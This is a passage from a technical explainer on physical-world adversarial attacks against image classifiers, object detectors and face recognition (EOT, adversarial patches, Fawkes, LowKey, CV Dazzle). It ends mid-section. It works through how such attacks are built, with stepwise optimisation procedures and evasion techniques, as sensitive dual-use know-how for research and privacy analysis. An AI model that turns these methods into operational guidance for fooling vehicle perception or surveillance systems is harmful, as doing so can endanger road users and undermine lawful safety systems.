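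Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods produce subtler noise, which depends on exact pixel values. Blur that averages two neighbouring pixels, for example, would remove noise that raised one by 8 and lowered the other by 8, but would keep noise that raised both by 8. The team also used software to apply one distortion at a time to 1,000 pictures. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression undid as many as 80–90% of the iterative examples. Changes in brightness and contrast undid less than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative examples and less than 20% of the least-likely-class ones.

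Noise designed to cause a confident mistake transfers better between models, but confidence did not help iterative noise survive being photographed. When the team used only pictures with confident predictions, survival with noise capped at 16 rose to 94.9% for FGSM but fell to 40.0% for the basic iterative method and 12.5% for the least-likely-class method.

Some of the surviving mistakes were unrelated to the noise, since the network also misclassified 20% to 36% of the clean photographs. With the noise capped at 4, the network correctly classified 75.8% of the photographs with least-likely-class noise and 76.8% of the clean ones, so the noise had almost no effect on accuracy at that level.

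### The objection from distance and angle

A flat page photographed with a phone is an easy case for the attacker. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, objected that a camera on a moving car photographs a road sign from many distances and angles. They computed noise for 100 pictures of stop signs using YOLO, a widely used object detector. They printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the printed signs were so small, this is like photographing a real sign from a few metres away.

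| Printed signs | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 65% | 28% |
| FGSM noise | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative noise | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS noise | 34% | 33% |

At 0.5 metres, the iterative and L-BFGS noise roughly halved the detection rate. At 1.5 metres, none of the noise lowered it noticeably.

Greater distance doesn't always weaken noise. Lu and colleagues also computed noise on a traffic-sign classifier. This noise was coarser, and its FGSM version lowered the detection rate from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. The team concluded that a perturbation works best at one distance, so a car could avoid most mistakes by taking a majority vote over many frames. When they fixed altered posters to a real stop sign and drove towards it, the detector rarely made a mistake. In one case it reported a sports ball for only two frames.

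However, none of these attacks took distance or angle into account when computing the noise. Lu and colleagues also acknowledged that they wasted effort in their attack on YOLO by targeting irrelevant outputs, such as box coordinates. They asked whether anyone could make a pattern that works under most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

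### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that such patterns exist. Their method was expectation over transformation (EOT). An ordinary attack maximises log P(y | x'), the log-probability of the target label y for a single picture x'. EOT maximises an average over many simulated views:

average over t from T of [ log P(y | t(x')) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x')) − LAB(t(x))‖ ].

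Here x is the original picture or surface pattern and x' is the altered one. Each t is a simulated way of viewing them, such as a rotation combined with a change of lighting, and T is the range of views the attacker chooses. The second term measures how different the two versions look in each view, using LAB, a colour scale on which distances roughly match perceived differences. A larger λ keeps the altered pattern closer to the original.

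Athalye and colleagues used EOT to colour a model turtle so that a classifier would label it "rifle". One optimisation step works like this:

1. Draw 40 random views, each with its own rotation, camera distance, background, lighting, colour error and sensor noise. To save computation, the attacker can reuse up to 80% of the views from the previous step.
2. Render the turtle in each view. For a given view, each pixel of the rendering is a weighted sum of points on the turtle's surface plus a constant, so the rendering is Mx' + b.
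3. Run the classifier on all the renderings and calculate how the objective responds to each rendered pixel. The weights in M convert this into a gradient for each point on the surface.
4. Average the gradients over the 40 views.
5. Change the surface slightly in the direction of the average, and bring any impossible colour values back into the valid range.

The averaging cancels changes that help in some views and hurt in others. Suppose that, across only four views, the gradients for one point on the shell are +5, −4, +3 and −4, and those for another point are +1, +2, +1 and +2. An attack computed from the first view alone would rely mainly on the first point. The averages over all four views are 0 and 1.5, so EOT leaves the first point unchanged and brightens the second.

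The team 3D-printed the turtle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, then took 100 photographs of each while moving around it. Inception v3 classified the ordinary versions correctly.

| Object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turtle (target "rifle") | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball (target "espresso") | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The other wrong labels were often close to the target, such as "revolver" for the turtle. In simulation, 200 altered patterns for ten objects produced their target label in 83.4% of views on average. The printed turtle's rate was about the same, and the baseball's was lower.

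The turtle shows that an adversarial pattern can survive a change of viewpoint. But the physical test covered only two objects and one classifier, to which the team had full access. The simulated camera distance varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, whereas Lu and colleagues tripled the distance in theirs. EOT does not guarantee that a pattern will work from views outside the chosen range, and a wider range generally requires a larger change to the surface.

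### The adversarial patch

The turtle's pattern still had to leave it looking like a turtle. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on hiding the change and designed a bright round sticker that makes a classifier report a toaster. They used a version of EOT that also averages over backgrounds:

maximise over p the average of log P(y | A(p, x, l, t)).

The function A rotates and scales the patch p according to t and pastes it into the picture x at location l. Because x, l and t vary at random, the finished patch has to work on almost any picture and in almost any position.

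In a demonstration of an adversarial patch, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When a printed sticker of the patch was placed beside the banana, it labelled the photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. The researchers had computed the patch on five networks, including VGG16. In digital tests on random photographs, the patch worked much better than a picture of a real toaster.

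Brown and colleagues think the patch works because a classifier must choose one label for a picture that may contain several things. The classifier learns to pick out the most prominent object, and the patch is stronger evidence for "toaster" than any real object is for its own label.

A visible pattern is also more likely to remain effective when photographed. If printing shifts a colour value by 20 steps out of 255, the shift can outweigh noise that changes the value by 8, but a patch that changes it by 150 still changes it by at least 130. The patch can also use large shapes, which blur less easily than differences between neighbouring pixels. It replaces whatever is behind it, so it does not depend on the exact values of the original picture.

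Brown and colleagues advise keeping the sticker within 20 degrees of upright. When they tried it on a phone app whose model they had not used, it had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

They also expected a detector, which can report several objects at once, to find the toaster without losing the banana. But Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, tested a patch that can stop YOLO from detecting nearby objects without covering them. It worked only within a limited distance, and in one digital test it had no effect on a tennis racket about 400 pixels away.

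In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues optimised black and white stickers using real photographs of signs and simulated changes, then stuck them on a stop sign. In video from a car driving towards the sign, their classifier identified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in 84.8% of the sampled frames. However, the researchers had cropped each frame to the sign by hand. Lu and colleagues stated their result in the title of their reply, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). By December, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) had demonstrated patterns that fooled detectors.

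### What printing and photography do to a pattern

A pattern on a page, an object or a person changes in several ways before a model processes it:

- Pose: turning the pattern away from the camera distorts its shape, and moving it further away makes it smaller.
- Resampling: each camera pixel averages the light from a small area of the surface, so finer detail disappears.
- Blur: poor focus or movement mixes neighbouring colours.
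- Noise and compression: both can hide fine detail.
- Colour shift: the printer and the camera both change the colours.
- Lighting: shadows, coloured lamps and overexposure change different parts of the pattern by different amounts.

Clothing also folds and stretches. Attack designers usually simulate some of these changes, but Wei and colleagues point out in their survey of physical attacks that it is often unclear how much each simulated change improves robustness.

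Software can reproduce changes of pose fairly well. Schack and colleagues photographed their patch in a room and also pasted it digitally into a picture of the same scene. Both versions kept working when turned by up to 40 degrees around two axes, but failed beyond 20 degrees around the third. The digital version was more effective overall.

A designer who knows the distance can also predict the effect of resampling. If a face 15 centimetres wide takes up 50 pixels of a frame, each pixel covers 3 millimetres, so a pattern of 1-millimetre stripes would blend into a single colour. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) simulated printed decals on vehicle roofs photographed from above. The attack's success rate against one model fell from 69.1% at heights of 19 to 30 metres to 3.6% at 50 to 63 metres.

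Printed colours are harder to predict without measuring the printer. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours. The median error was 14.4 on a scale where a difference of about 1 is barely visible, and the printed colours were on average 46% less vivid than those requested. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that 99.34% of pixels differed between digital patches and photographs of their printed versions, but this percentage gives little indication of how large the differences were.

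Designers can correct for much of this error. Athalye and colleagues included random colour errors among their simulated views, and others penalise colours that a printer cannot produce. *TRAP* (2026), which describes patches against robot control models, uses a small neural network to predict how each printed colour will look to the camera, trained on a colour chart and a photograph of its printed copy. Limiting the range of colours does not always weaken an attack. When Shrestha and colleagues allowed only colours that their printer could produce, the attack's success in simulation rose on three of six models that label each pixel of a picture, but fell on at least two of four detectors.

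Simulation captures lighting poorly. Schack and colleagues fixed the camera's exposure and turned up the lamps until parts of the picture were overexposed. The printed patch stopped working, but the digital patch worked at every simulated brightness. They then lit the scene with a coloured lamp and trained a small network to imitate its effect with digital colour changes. YOLO's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well it finds and labels objects, was 0.40 under the real lamp and 0.14 in the digital imitation, so the simulation greatly overstated the patch's effect. The test used one indoor scene with a handful of objects, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere.

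### How large the gap is

Physical tests are often too small to measure the gap between simulated and physical success rates. Shrestha and colleagues put printed decals on two model vehicles and compared 21 pairs of photographs with and without a decal. None of the decals hid a vehicle from the detector, while the success rate in simulation was 12.1%. But even if the true rate were 12.1%, 21 independent attempts would have about a 7% chance of producing no successes. The photographs came from only seven camera positions, so they were not fully independent, which makes the evidence weaker still.

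Their simulations also show the value of a control object. With a computed decal, the detector FCOS missed 5.3% of the vehicles it had previously found, compared with 4.9% with an ordinary decal of the same size. Without that comparison, a reader could attribute all the misses to the computed pattern.

In robotics, studies differ on how much effectiveness attacks lose between simulation and the real world. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) reports only a slight loss when researchers turned simulated patterns into real cubes and cylinders to mislead a robot. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports a larger loss and attributes it to clutter, noise, motion blur and stronger perspective distortion in real scenes.

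Including the real printer and camera in the optimisation can reduce the gap. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats Kurakin's experiment with six pictures and an iPhone. Ordinary FGSM and PGD noise stopped working once printed. The researchers then calculated the loss from photographs of the prints and updated the digital pictures as if printing and photography had changed nothing. In many tests, the classifier then got none of the photographs right, even though the caps on the noise were no higher than Kurakin's. Faint noise can therefore still work through a camera, at least when the attacker can use the equipment to compute it. The same noise performed poorly on the original image files.

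Simulation can also underestimate a perturbation's effect. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026), 28 perturbations that looked harmless in simulation made a physical robot go out of bounds. Differences in friction, the robot's movement, lighting and the camera may explain some of these failures.

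## Altered photographs against face search: Fawkes and LowKey

Some privacy tools add a digital perturbation to a person's photographs before she posts them online. If a face search company later copies them, it stores misleading embeddings under her name. When a camera then takes an unaltered picture of her, the company's software should find no match or match her to somebody else.

Researchers call this data poisoning, because the user tampers with the data a system learns from. The stored, named photographs are called the gallery, and the new picture is called the probe. A company can train a classifier on the gallery or look for the stored embedding closest to the probe. Fawkes was designed mainly against the first kind of system, and LowKey mainly against the second.

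### How Fawkes alters a photograph

In *Fawkes*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) call their perturbation a "cloak". They assume that the company collects photographs of many people from the web, cannot tell which ones users have altered, and trains on them all. To turn faces into embeddings, the company may use a ready-made network (a feature extractor) or train its own.

A cloak could push a photograph's embedding away from its original position in any direction. Fawkes instead pulls it towards the face of another person, the target. This speeds up the search and avoids extreme embeddings that the company might notice. The program works as follows:

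1. Pick a number of people at random from a public collection of faces, and average each person's embeddings to get a centre.
2. Measure the distance from each centre to the closest of the user's own photographs. The person with the greatest distance becomes the target.
3. Pair each of the user's photographs x with a random photograph t of the target, and compute a cloak δ that minimises

distance(Φ(t), Φ(x + δ)) + λ · max(|δ| − ρ, 0).

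Φ is the feature extractor. The first term shrinks as the embedding of the altered photograph approaches the target's. The second term is zero while the visible change |δ| stays within a budget ρ, and λ sets the penalty for exceeding it. Fawkes measures the visible change with DSSIM, which compares the structure of two pictures and matches human perception more closely than a per-pixel cap. The usual budget was 0.007, which Shan and colleagues describe as barely detectable.

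Suppose embeddings had only two numbers. Alice's real face lies near (1, 1), and Fawkes has moved her posted photographs to (9, 8). Beth, who is also in the company's database, lies at (3, 2). A new photograph of Alice lands at (1, 2), which is 2 units from Beth and 10 units from Alice's altered photographs, so the software identifies her as Beth. The target doesn't have to be in the database, but someone in it must be closer to Alice's real face than her altered photographs are. In one test, Fawkes prevented recognition in 68% of cases when the database held two people and in more than 99% when it held more than six.

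Wenger and colleagues point out that if the user of such a tool commits a crime, the police could arrest the person whose name the face recognition software mistakenly returns.

Alice does not know which feature extractor the company uses, and cloaks computed on one extractor sometimes moved the embedding only slightly in another. Shan and colleagues therefore adversarially trained the extractor that computes the cloaks, so that it relies on less fragile patterns. The resulting cloaks prevented recognition at least 95% of the time across four extractors.

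### Fawkes against commercial services

For a more realistic test, the team collected 82 photographs of one co-author. They uploaded 50 to three commercial services as the gallery and used the other 32, unaltered, as probes. The table shows how often each service failed to recognise the co-author.

| Service | No cloak | Ordinary cloak | Cloak from the adversarially trained extractor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
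| Microsoft Azure Face | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The control column rules out ordinary misses, but the test covers only one face, with only 32 probes. Even for that face, a service that recognised 9% of such pictures would miss all 32 about one time in twenty.

The test also assumed that the company had no unaltered photograph of the user. In a separate experiment on public figures, protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of a person's gallery photographs were unaltered. Shan and colleagues suggest opening a second account under another name and filling it with pictures whose embeddings resemble the user's real face. The software may then label new photographs of the user with the second account's name. In a test where the user and the company had the same feature extractor, one such account kept protection above 87% as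 long as fewer than 31% of the user's photographs were unaltered.

### LowKey and the stored gallery

Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, object that large face search systems usually don't train on each person's photographs. They use a fixed network and search for the nearest stored embeddings. LowKey has no target person. It pushes the embedding of each gallery photograph away from the original in whatever direction works best. Apart from scaling factors, it maximises

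the average over i of [ ‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(x'))‖² + ‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(G(x')))‖² ] − α · LPIPS(x, x').

Here x is the original photograph, x' is the altered one and fᵢ is one of four recognition networks. A detects, aligns and shrinks the face, so the optimisation accounts for processing that weakens much other noise. G is a slight blur. Including a blurred copy favours smooth changes over fine noise, which a filter could remove. LPIPS estimates how different the two pictures look to a person, and α sets the weight of that estimate.

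The team tested LowKey on FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of 530 celebrities. They altered every gallery photograph of 100 celebrities and left the rest unchanged. For Rekognition, they also added a million pictures of other people to the gallery. Rank-1 accuracy in the table below is the share of probes for which the closest gallery photograph shows the right person. Rank-50 accuracy is the share for which the right person appears among the 50 closest photographs, which is closer to what a police investigator reviewing a list of candidates would get.

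| Service and measure | Unaltered gallery | Gallery altered with Fawkes | Gallery altered with LowKey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rekognition, rank 1 | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Rekognition, rank 50 | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Azure, rank 1 | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

Fawkes did far worse in this test than in its designers' own, although Cherepanova and colleagues ran the official code at its highest setting. At rank 50, it made almost no difference. The two tests used different people, different gallery sizes and possibly different versions of the software, so the table cannot show which difference mattered most.

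LowKey's own results were weaker on full-size photographs, the kind most people would use it on. In a test with ten people, Rekognition still ranked the right person among the 50 closest matches for 32.5% of probes, compared with 98.5% when the gallery was unaltered and 94.5% when it was altered more gently. Protection improved when each person had only five gallery photographs, so Cherepanova and colleagues advise users to post new profile pictures less often.

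Users also have to accept visible damage to their photographs. LowKey changes the texture of the skin and adds spots, while Fawkes can leave marks that look like a moustache or lines on the nose. When Cherepanova and colleagues increased LowKey's penalty for visible changes from 0.05 to 0.08, Rekognition's rank-50 accuracy on the celebrity photographs rose from 2.4% to 17.2%.

### Why a posted photograph is a weak defence

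Someone who posts an altered photograph cannot change it after a company has copied it. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue that the approach will therefore fail, because the company can study the alteration, retrain its model, or keep the photograph until someone invents a better recogniser. Faces change slowly enough for a model trained on pictures of a person at 20 to recognise them at 30, so an alteration has to defeat every recogniser of the next decade or so.

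Better alterations do not restore people's protection, because a company whose model resists the old alterations can build its gallery from old photographs alone. It can ignore newer photographs until it has a model that handles those too. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore reject the idea of an arms race between people who alter their photographs and companies that run face search.

Unlike someone who posts an altered photograph, someone who alters their appearance in front of a camera can adapt to the recogniser the operator has already chosen. They keep this advantage only if the operator discards the footage, because they can't change a stored recording to counter a recogniser adopted later.

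#### Retraining

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested Fawkes and LowKey on FaceScrub, treating one celebrity at a time as the user. They altered all of that person's gallery photographs at the strongest setting, searched with unaltered probes, and averaged the results over 20 users.

The tools worked against an ordinary recogniser called WebFace, which named the wrong person for 55% to 77% of the users' probes, compared with 8% for people without protection. The researchers then acted as the company would, running photographs of 265 other celebrities through the public tools and training WebFace to give the altered and unaltered versions the same name. ICLR Blogposts' *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall* reports that the error rate afterwards was 5% to 8% for protected and unprotected people. None of the 20 users was among the 265, so the model had learned to resist the alteration itself.

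This is easier than defending an image classifier with adversarial training, because the noise stays the same, whereas a classifier's attacker can compute new noise for the retrained network. A tool could in principle give each user a secret, random variation, so that training on one person's photographs would not help with another's. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say that designing such a tool is an open problem, and note that a company could still wait for a better recogniser.

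They also trained a small network to detect altered photographs, using pictures of 25 people. Tested on pictures of 20 other people, it detected 99.8% of the photographs altered with LowKey or with Fawkes at its strongest setting, and almost every photograph it flagged had been altered. A company could use such a detector to discard altered photographs and keep any ordinary ones, and the police could use it to single out people who are trying to avoid face recognition.

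#### Waiting

The second experiment needed no knowledge of the tools. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested how well noise made for older classifiers works on newer ones. They used PGD to compute noise that cut the accuracy of four image classifiers available in 2015 from 93% to zero, then gave the same altered pictures to later classifiers. An answer counted as accurate if the right label was among the network's five best guesses.

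| Classifier | Year | Unaltered pictures | Altered pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-101 | 2015 | 93% | 36% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 2016 | 95% | 44% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | 2018 | 98% | 79% |
| ViT-16 | 2020 | 97% | 86% |

The improvement was uneven, and two networks from 2019 scored only 61%. But a company needs only one recogniser that resists the noise.

The first public version of Fawkes, released in July 2020, greatly increased errors only on WebFace, the face recogniser it used to compute its cloaks. Version 1.0, released in April 2021, used a new model to compute them. It caused a 100% error rate on that model and also worked on several older recognisers, but it failed against MagFace, which had come out a month earlier. Updating did not protect people who had already used the first version. When half of a user's photographs had old cloaks and half had new ones, the error rate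 on Version 1.0's model was 6%.

LowKey did better and fooled every conventional face recogniser in the test, including MagFace. It mostly failed against a version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, which the researchers had trained further on faces. This model recognised 92% of ordinary probes, and still recognised 84% when the gallery photographs had been altered with LowKey.

CLIP was slightly less accurate than the best face recognisers on ordinary photographs, which might deter a company from using it. The researchers therefore ran MagFace first and used the robust CLIP model only when MagFace's match had low confidence. Fewer than 2% of ordinary pictures needed both models, and overall accuracy was at least as good as with MagFace alone.

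#### How far the experiments reach

The experiments used tidy collections of celebrity photographs and protected only one person at a time, which may have helped the company. Other choices helped the user. The software succeeded only if it ranked the right person first, and the faces were already aligned, so the alterations did not have to survive unknown processing.

All of a user's gallery photographs were also altered, which is rare in practice. When Radiya-Dixit and colleagues left a single photograph unaltered, protection fell sharply. A company can exploit this by using only photographs posted before the first of these tools came out. Most people with a long history online would have no defence against that, even with a perfect tool.

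Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also warn that some people who would otherwise have kept their photographs offline may post them because they trust the tool, and end up with less privacy than before. They conclude that only legislation can solve the problem.

### The Fawkes team's response

Shan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they were "under no illusion" that Fawkes was future-proof, and hoped that later work would lead to lasting protection. Ben Zhao, one of the team's leaders, was more optimistic at the launch. He told UChicago CS, his department's news site, that people might find short-term countermeasures but such tools would have a significant role in the long run.

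Microsoft seems to have countered Fawkes within a year. According to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026), the Fawkes team reported evidence in early 2021 that Microsoft had trained Azure to resist the program, and updated it. An update can help only with photographs that users have not yet posted.

In a later review, Wenger and three colleagues, who all worked on Fawkes, cite the rebuttal and concede that no existing tool strongly protects against recognisers that keep improving. A company can try to defeat the alterations in a photograph as often as it likes, and it needs to succeed only once.

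They are more hopeful about people who already have ordinary photographs online, because they think adding altered photographs can gradually make the system's representation of a person less accurate. This is plausible for a classifier trained on the whole collection, but less so for a nearest-neighbour search, where the old photograph keeps its embedding however many altered ones are added. FoggySight, a related tool, addresses this by having many users alter their photographs to resemble one person, so that other people's names displace that person's in the list of candidates. Wenger and colleagues suggest that photo-sharing sites could organise this, and could also do more to stop companies from copying photographs. Neither measure affects a company that already has the old photographs.

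### Makeup drawn into the file

Other tools disguise the perturbation as makeup, which a viewer would accept as part of the photograph. AMT-GAN uses a generative network to copy a makeup style from one photograph to another while shifting the face's embedding towards that of a chosen person. CLIP2Protect uses a written description of the makeup instead of a reference photograph.

These tools add lipstick and eyeshadow only to the image file, and a camera that photographs the same person later records a bare face. The software can also change shading and texture in ways that no cosmetic could reproduce, so the tools' success rates are not evidence of how well makeup on skin would work.

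Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026), in *Adv-TGD*, use a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise, to edit the face more generally. Given a source photograph and a target person, their program works like this:

1. Align both faces and draw a soft mask over the parts of the source face that matter most to recognisers.
2. Convert the source face into the diffusion model's internal representation and add a fixed amount of noise.
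3. Let the diffusion model remove the noise, guided by a description of the target that a vision-language model has written.
4. Restore the original outside the mask, and measure how close the edited face is to the target and to the source in several recognisers.
5. Adjust a small set of added weights to bring the face closer to the target and further from the source, and repeat from step 2.

After 65 rounds, the program pastes the face back into the photograph. Four recognisers accepted the result as the target person in an average of 85.9% of attempts. That was 3 percentage points better than DiffAIM, which draws makeup with a diffusion model, and 16 points better than P3-Mask, which adds noise.

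Ahmadieh and Karimian present this as an impersonation attack, and their measure does not fully show how well it protects privacy. An altered photograph can score above the threshold for both its owner and the target. The program penalises similarity to the source, but a person hoping to disappear from face search needs to know how often this prevents a match with their own face. The results also depend on the choice of threshold, as they did for AMT-GAN.

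### Newer recognisers and purification

The high success rates in 2026 were measured partly on older recognisers, so they do not show that the tools have caught up with face recognition. One of the four recognisers in the Adv-TGD test, FaceNet, dates from 2015, and another, IR152, is a type of network that LowKey's designers were already using in 2021. The MagFace and CLIP results are better evidence of how a tool performs against a newer recogniser. Fawkes was still available to download in early 2026, but BGR says it is unclear whether other companies have learned to get around it.

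A company can also try purification, which means cleaning a photograph before computing its embedding, but simple filters do not work well. When Shan and colleagues blurred cloaked photographs, protection stayed above 98% while the system's accuracy on other people fell by up to 18%. When Cherepanova and colleagues blurred LowKey photographs, eight recognisers identified at most 1% of probes at rank 1, compared with 13% to 23% for photographs altered without LowKey's blur term. Saving the photographs as JPEG files raised Rekognition's rank-50 accuracy only from 2.4% to 3.8%.

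These filters were general-purpose, so the tests are weak evidence of how the alterations would fare against a cleaning step that a company designed for a particular tool. Anyone can run photographs through a public tool and obtain thousands of pairs of original and altered images. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used such pairs to retrain a recogniser, and a company could use them to train a network that removes the alteration. In a 2026 survey of ways to hide identity in pictures, Wei and colleagues judge changes made after capture more vulnerable to re-identification than changes made in front of the camera or inside it.

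### Photographs from someone else's camera

The method can help the woman at the station only if she altered every useful photograph of her in the operator's gallery before the operator obtained it. Altering her own files does not change pictures that other people take.

A person who alters her photographs controls few of the likely sources of reference images for face search. Wenger and colleagues rate a person's control as medium for photographs on their own social media accounts and low for those that friends post, companies sell, surveillance cameras record or governments hold. The FBI's face search has used driving licence photographs, and US Customs and Border Protection uses passport photographs. Some operators also add the pictures they search with to the gallery, so an ordinary camera image that identifies her once can become an unaltered reference for later searches.

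Even an accidental appearance in a photograph may be enough to identify someone. Wenger and colleagues cite a case in which Clearview AI identified a person from a single stored photograph that showed their face only as a faint reflection in a mirror.

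## CV Dazzle: makeup and hair against early face detectors

People who want to avoid recognition in other people's photographs have to change what the camera records. In 2010, the artist Adam Harvey designed makeup and hairstyles for this purpose as his master's thesis at New York University. Harvey explains on the project's web page, *CV Dazzle*, that the name is short for "computer vision dazzle" and refers to the bold shapes that navies painted on ships in the First World War to disguise their size and direction.

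Harvey aimed the makeup at the face detector, because a face that the detector misses never reaches the recogniser.

### How the Viola-Jones detector works

Harvey designed his first looks against the Viola-Jones detector, which came free with OpenCV, a popular software library. *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes the detector, which was built to be fast enough for live video. It uses only brightness, not colour. It moves a square window across the picture, decides at each position whether the window contains a face, and repeats the scan with larger windows.

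The decision depends on rectangle features, the simplest of which is the total brightness of one rectangle minus that of an equal rectangle beside it. A window of 24 by 24 pixels has more than 180,000 possible features, so a training program selected the ones that best separate faces from everything else. The first feature it selected compares a strip across the eyes with a strip across the upper cheeks, because the eyes are usually darker. The second compares the eyes with the bridge of the nose, which is usually lighter.

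Adding up the pixels in every rectangle separately would be slow. The detector instead makes one pass over the picture i and builds a table called the integral image. Each entry is the sum of all pixels above and to the left of a point, including the point itself:

ii(x, y) = sum of i(x', y') over all x' ≤ x and y' ≤ y.

Four entries then give the total for a rectangle of any size. Suppose the table holds 3,800 at the bottom right corner of a rectangle, 1,900 at the top right, 2,100 at the bottom left and 1,000 at the top left. The total is 3,800 − 1,900 − 2,100 + 1,000 = 800. The 1,000 is added back because both subtractions removed the area it covers.

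Each feature adds its weight to the score for "face" if its value is on the right side of a threshold. The weight is log((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is the feature's error rate in training. A feature that is wrong 20% of the time has a weight of 1.39, and one that is wrong 45% of the time has a weight of 0.20. A few accurate features can therefore outweigh many less accurate ones.

The detector groups its features into stages. A window passes a stage if the weighted votes of that stage's features reach a threshold, and the detector discards the window as soon as it fails a stage. This sequence, called a cascade, saves time because most windows contain no face and fail early. Viola and Jones's detector had 38 stages with 6,061 features, but it evaluated an average of ten features per window on a test set of 130 pictures. According to Harvey, the ready-made cascades in OpenCV had about 20 to 25 stages.

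### Why makeup could stop it

Suppose the strip across a woman's eyes has an average brightness of 80, the strip across her cheeks averages 140, and each contains 40 pixels. The first feature's value is (140 − 80) × 40 = 2,400. If the threshold is 1,000, the feature counts as evidence of a face. Dark paint that lowers the brightness of her cheeks to 90 reduces the value to 400, so the feature no longer counts as evidence of a face. Darkening her whole face equally would not help her avoid detection, because the detector adjusts for the contrast of each window.

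Dark paint or a lock of hair across the bridge of the nose weakens the second feature in the same way. DIS Magazine's *How to Hide from Machines*, which presents three of Harvey's looks, warns that ordinary eyeliner and eye shadow have the opposite effect and make a face easier to detect. It recommends an "anti-face", in which the normally light areas are dark. Areas that vary widely between people, such as the beard area, matter less for detection.

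Asymmetry helps a face evade detection because Viola and Jones trained their detector on 4,916 frontal faces and their mirror images, which favours symmetrical patterns. Hair over one eye or paint on one cheek disrupts those patterns.

Small losses at each stage also compound across the cascade. If each of 22 stages independently passed 99.5% of faces, about 90% of faces would pass all of them. If makeup cut the rate at each stage to 80%, fewer than 1% would. Real stages are not independent, however. Several overlapping windows also usually fit the same face, so a look has to make the detector reject nearly all of them.

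### Harvey's looks and results

Harvey used a genetic algorithm to find the images that the face detector scored as most like a face. The algorithm starts with a set of candidate images, keeps those that score best, and combines and randomly alters them to make the next set. The resulting images had dark areas around the eyes and under the nose, a consistent nose bridge and strong symmetry. Harvey then used makeup and hair to reverse or hide these features.

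He tested photographs of the first five looks on four of OpenCV's ready-made cascades, three for frontal faces and one for profiles. "Blocked" means that the cascade did not find the face.

| Look | Made for | Frontal, default | Frontal, "alt" | Frontal, "alt2" | Side view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Master's thesis, 2010 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Not blocked |
| 2 | DIS Magazine, 2010 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
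| 3 | DIS Magazine, 2010 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| 4 | DIS Magazine, 2010 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| 5 | *New York Times*, 2013 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

A system that ran all four cascades would have found the first face. The table has no control photographs of the same people without makeup, but ordinary misses are unlikely to explain the results. Even at the strictest setting Viola and Jones reported, their detector found 76.1% of faces. A detector that missed 23.9% of faces at random would miss five in a row less than once in a thousand attempts.

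The results apply only to still photographs in visible light. The models faced the camera in even lighting, as in a passport photograph, and Harvey warns that overhead or more direct light would move the shadows and could change the outcome. A detector also has many chances to detect the face of a person walking past a camera. *Can we still avoid automatic face detection?* points out that a few successful detections are enough to start building a model of someone's face.

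### Why the looks stopped working

For some years, so many systems used Viola-Jones that Harvey calls it a single point of failure. Anyone could download the cascades, test a look at home, and expect it to work against other systems. Harvey estimates that security systems stopped using Viola-Jones between 2013 and 2016, although *Spoofing 2D Face Detection* (2016) still called it the industry standard.

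Convolutional neural networks replaced the Viola-Jones detector. They learn their own features, which can be much more complex than differences in brightness between rectangles, and training on varied photographs enables them to find faces that are turned or partly covered. If makeup or hair reverses a few contrasts, such a detector still has plenty of other evidence to use.

A look can quickly become outdated, as happened with Facebook's software. DIS Magazine reported that its looks had also been validated against Facebook. By 2016, according to *Can we still avoid automatic face detection?*, Facebook's detector found the face in an example photograph of dazzle makeup, though it missed the faces in some others. Hair alone gave little protection. The detector found 90.9% of the faces in 33 photographs of people with hair partly covering their faces.

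The area around the eyes still mattered for detection. When the researchers drew a thick black bar across the eyes in 100 test photographs, Facebook detected 21% of the faces. With a white bar, it detected 2%, perhaps because white also removed the dark shadows that detectors rely on. Harvey had exploited the same contrast, but makeup cannot cover the eyes completely, as these bars did.

### A strategy instead of a pattern

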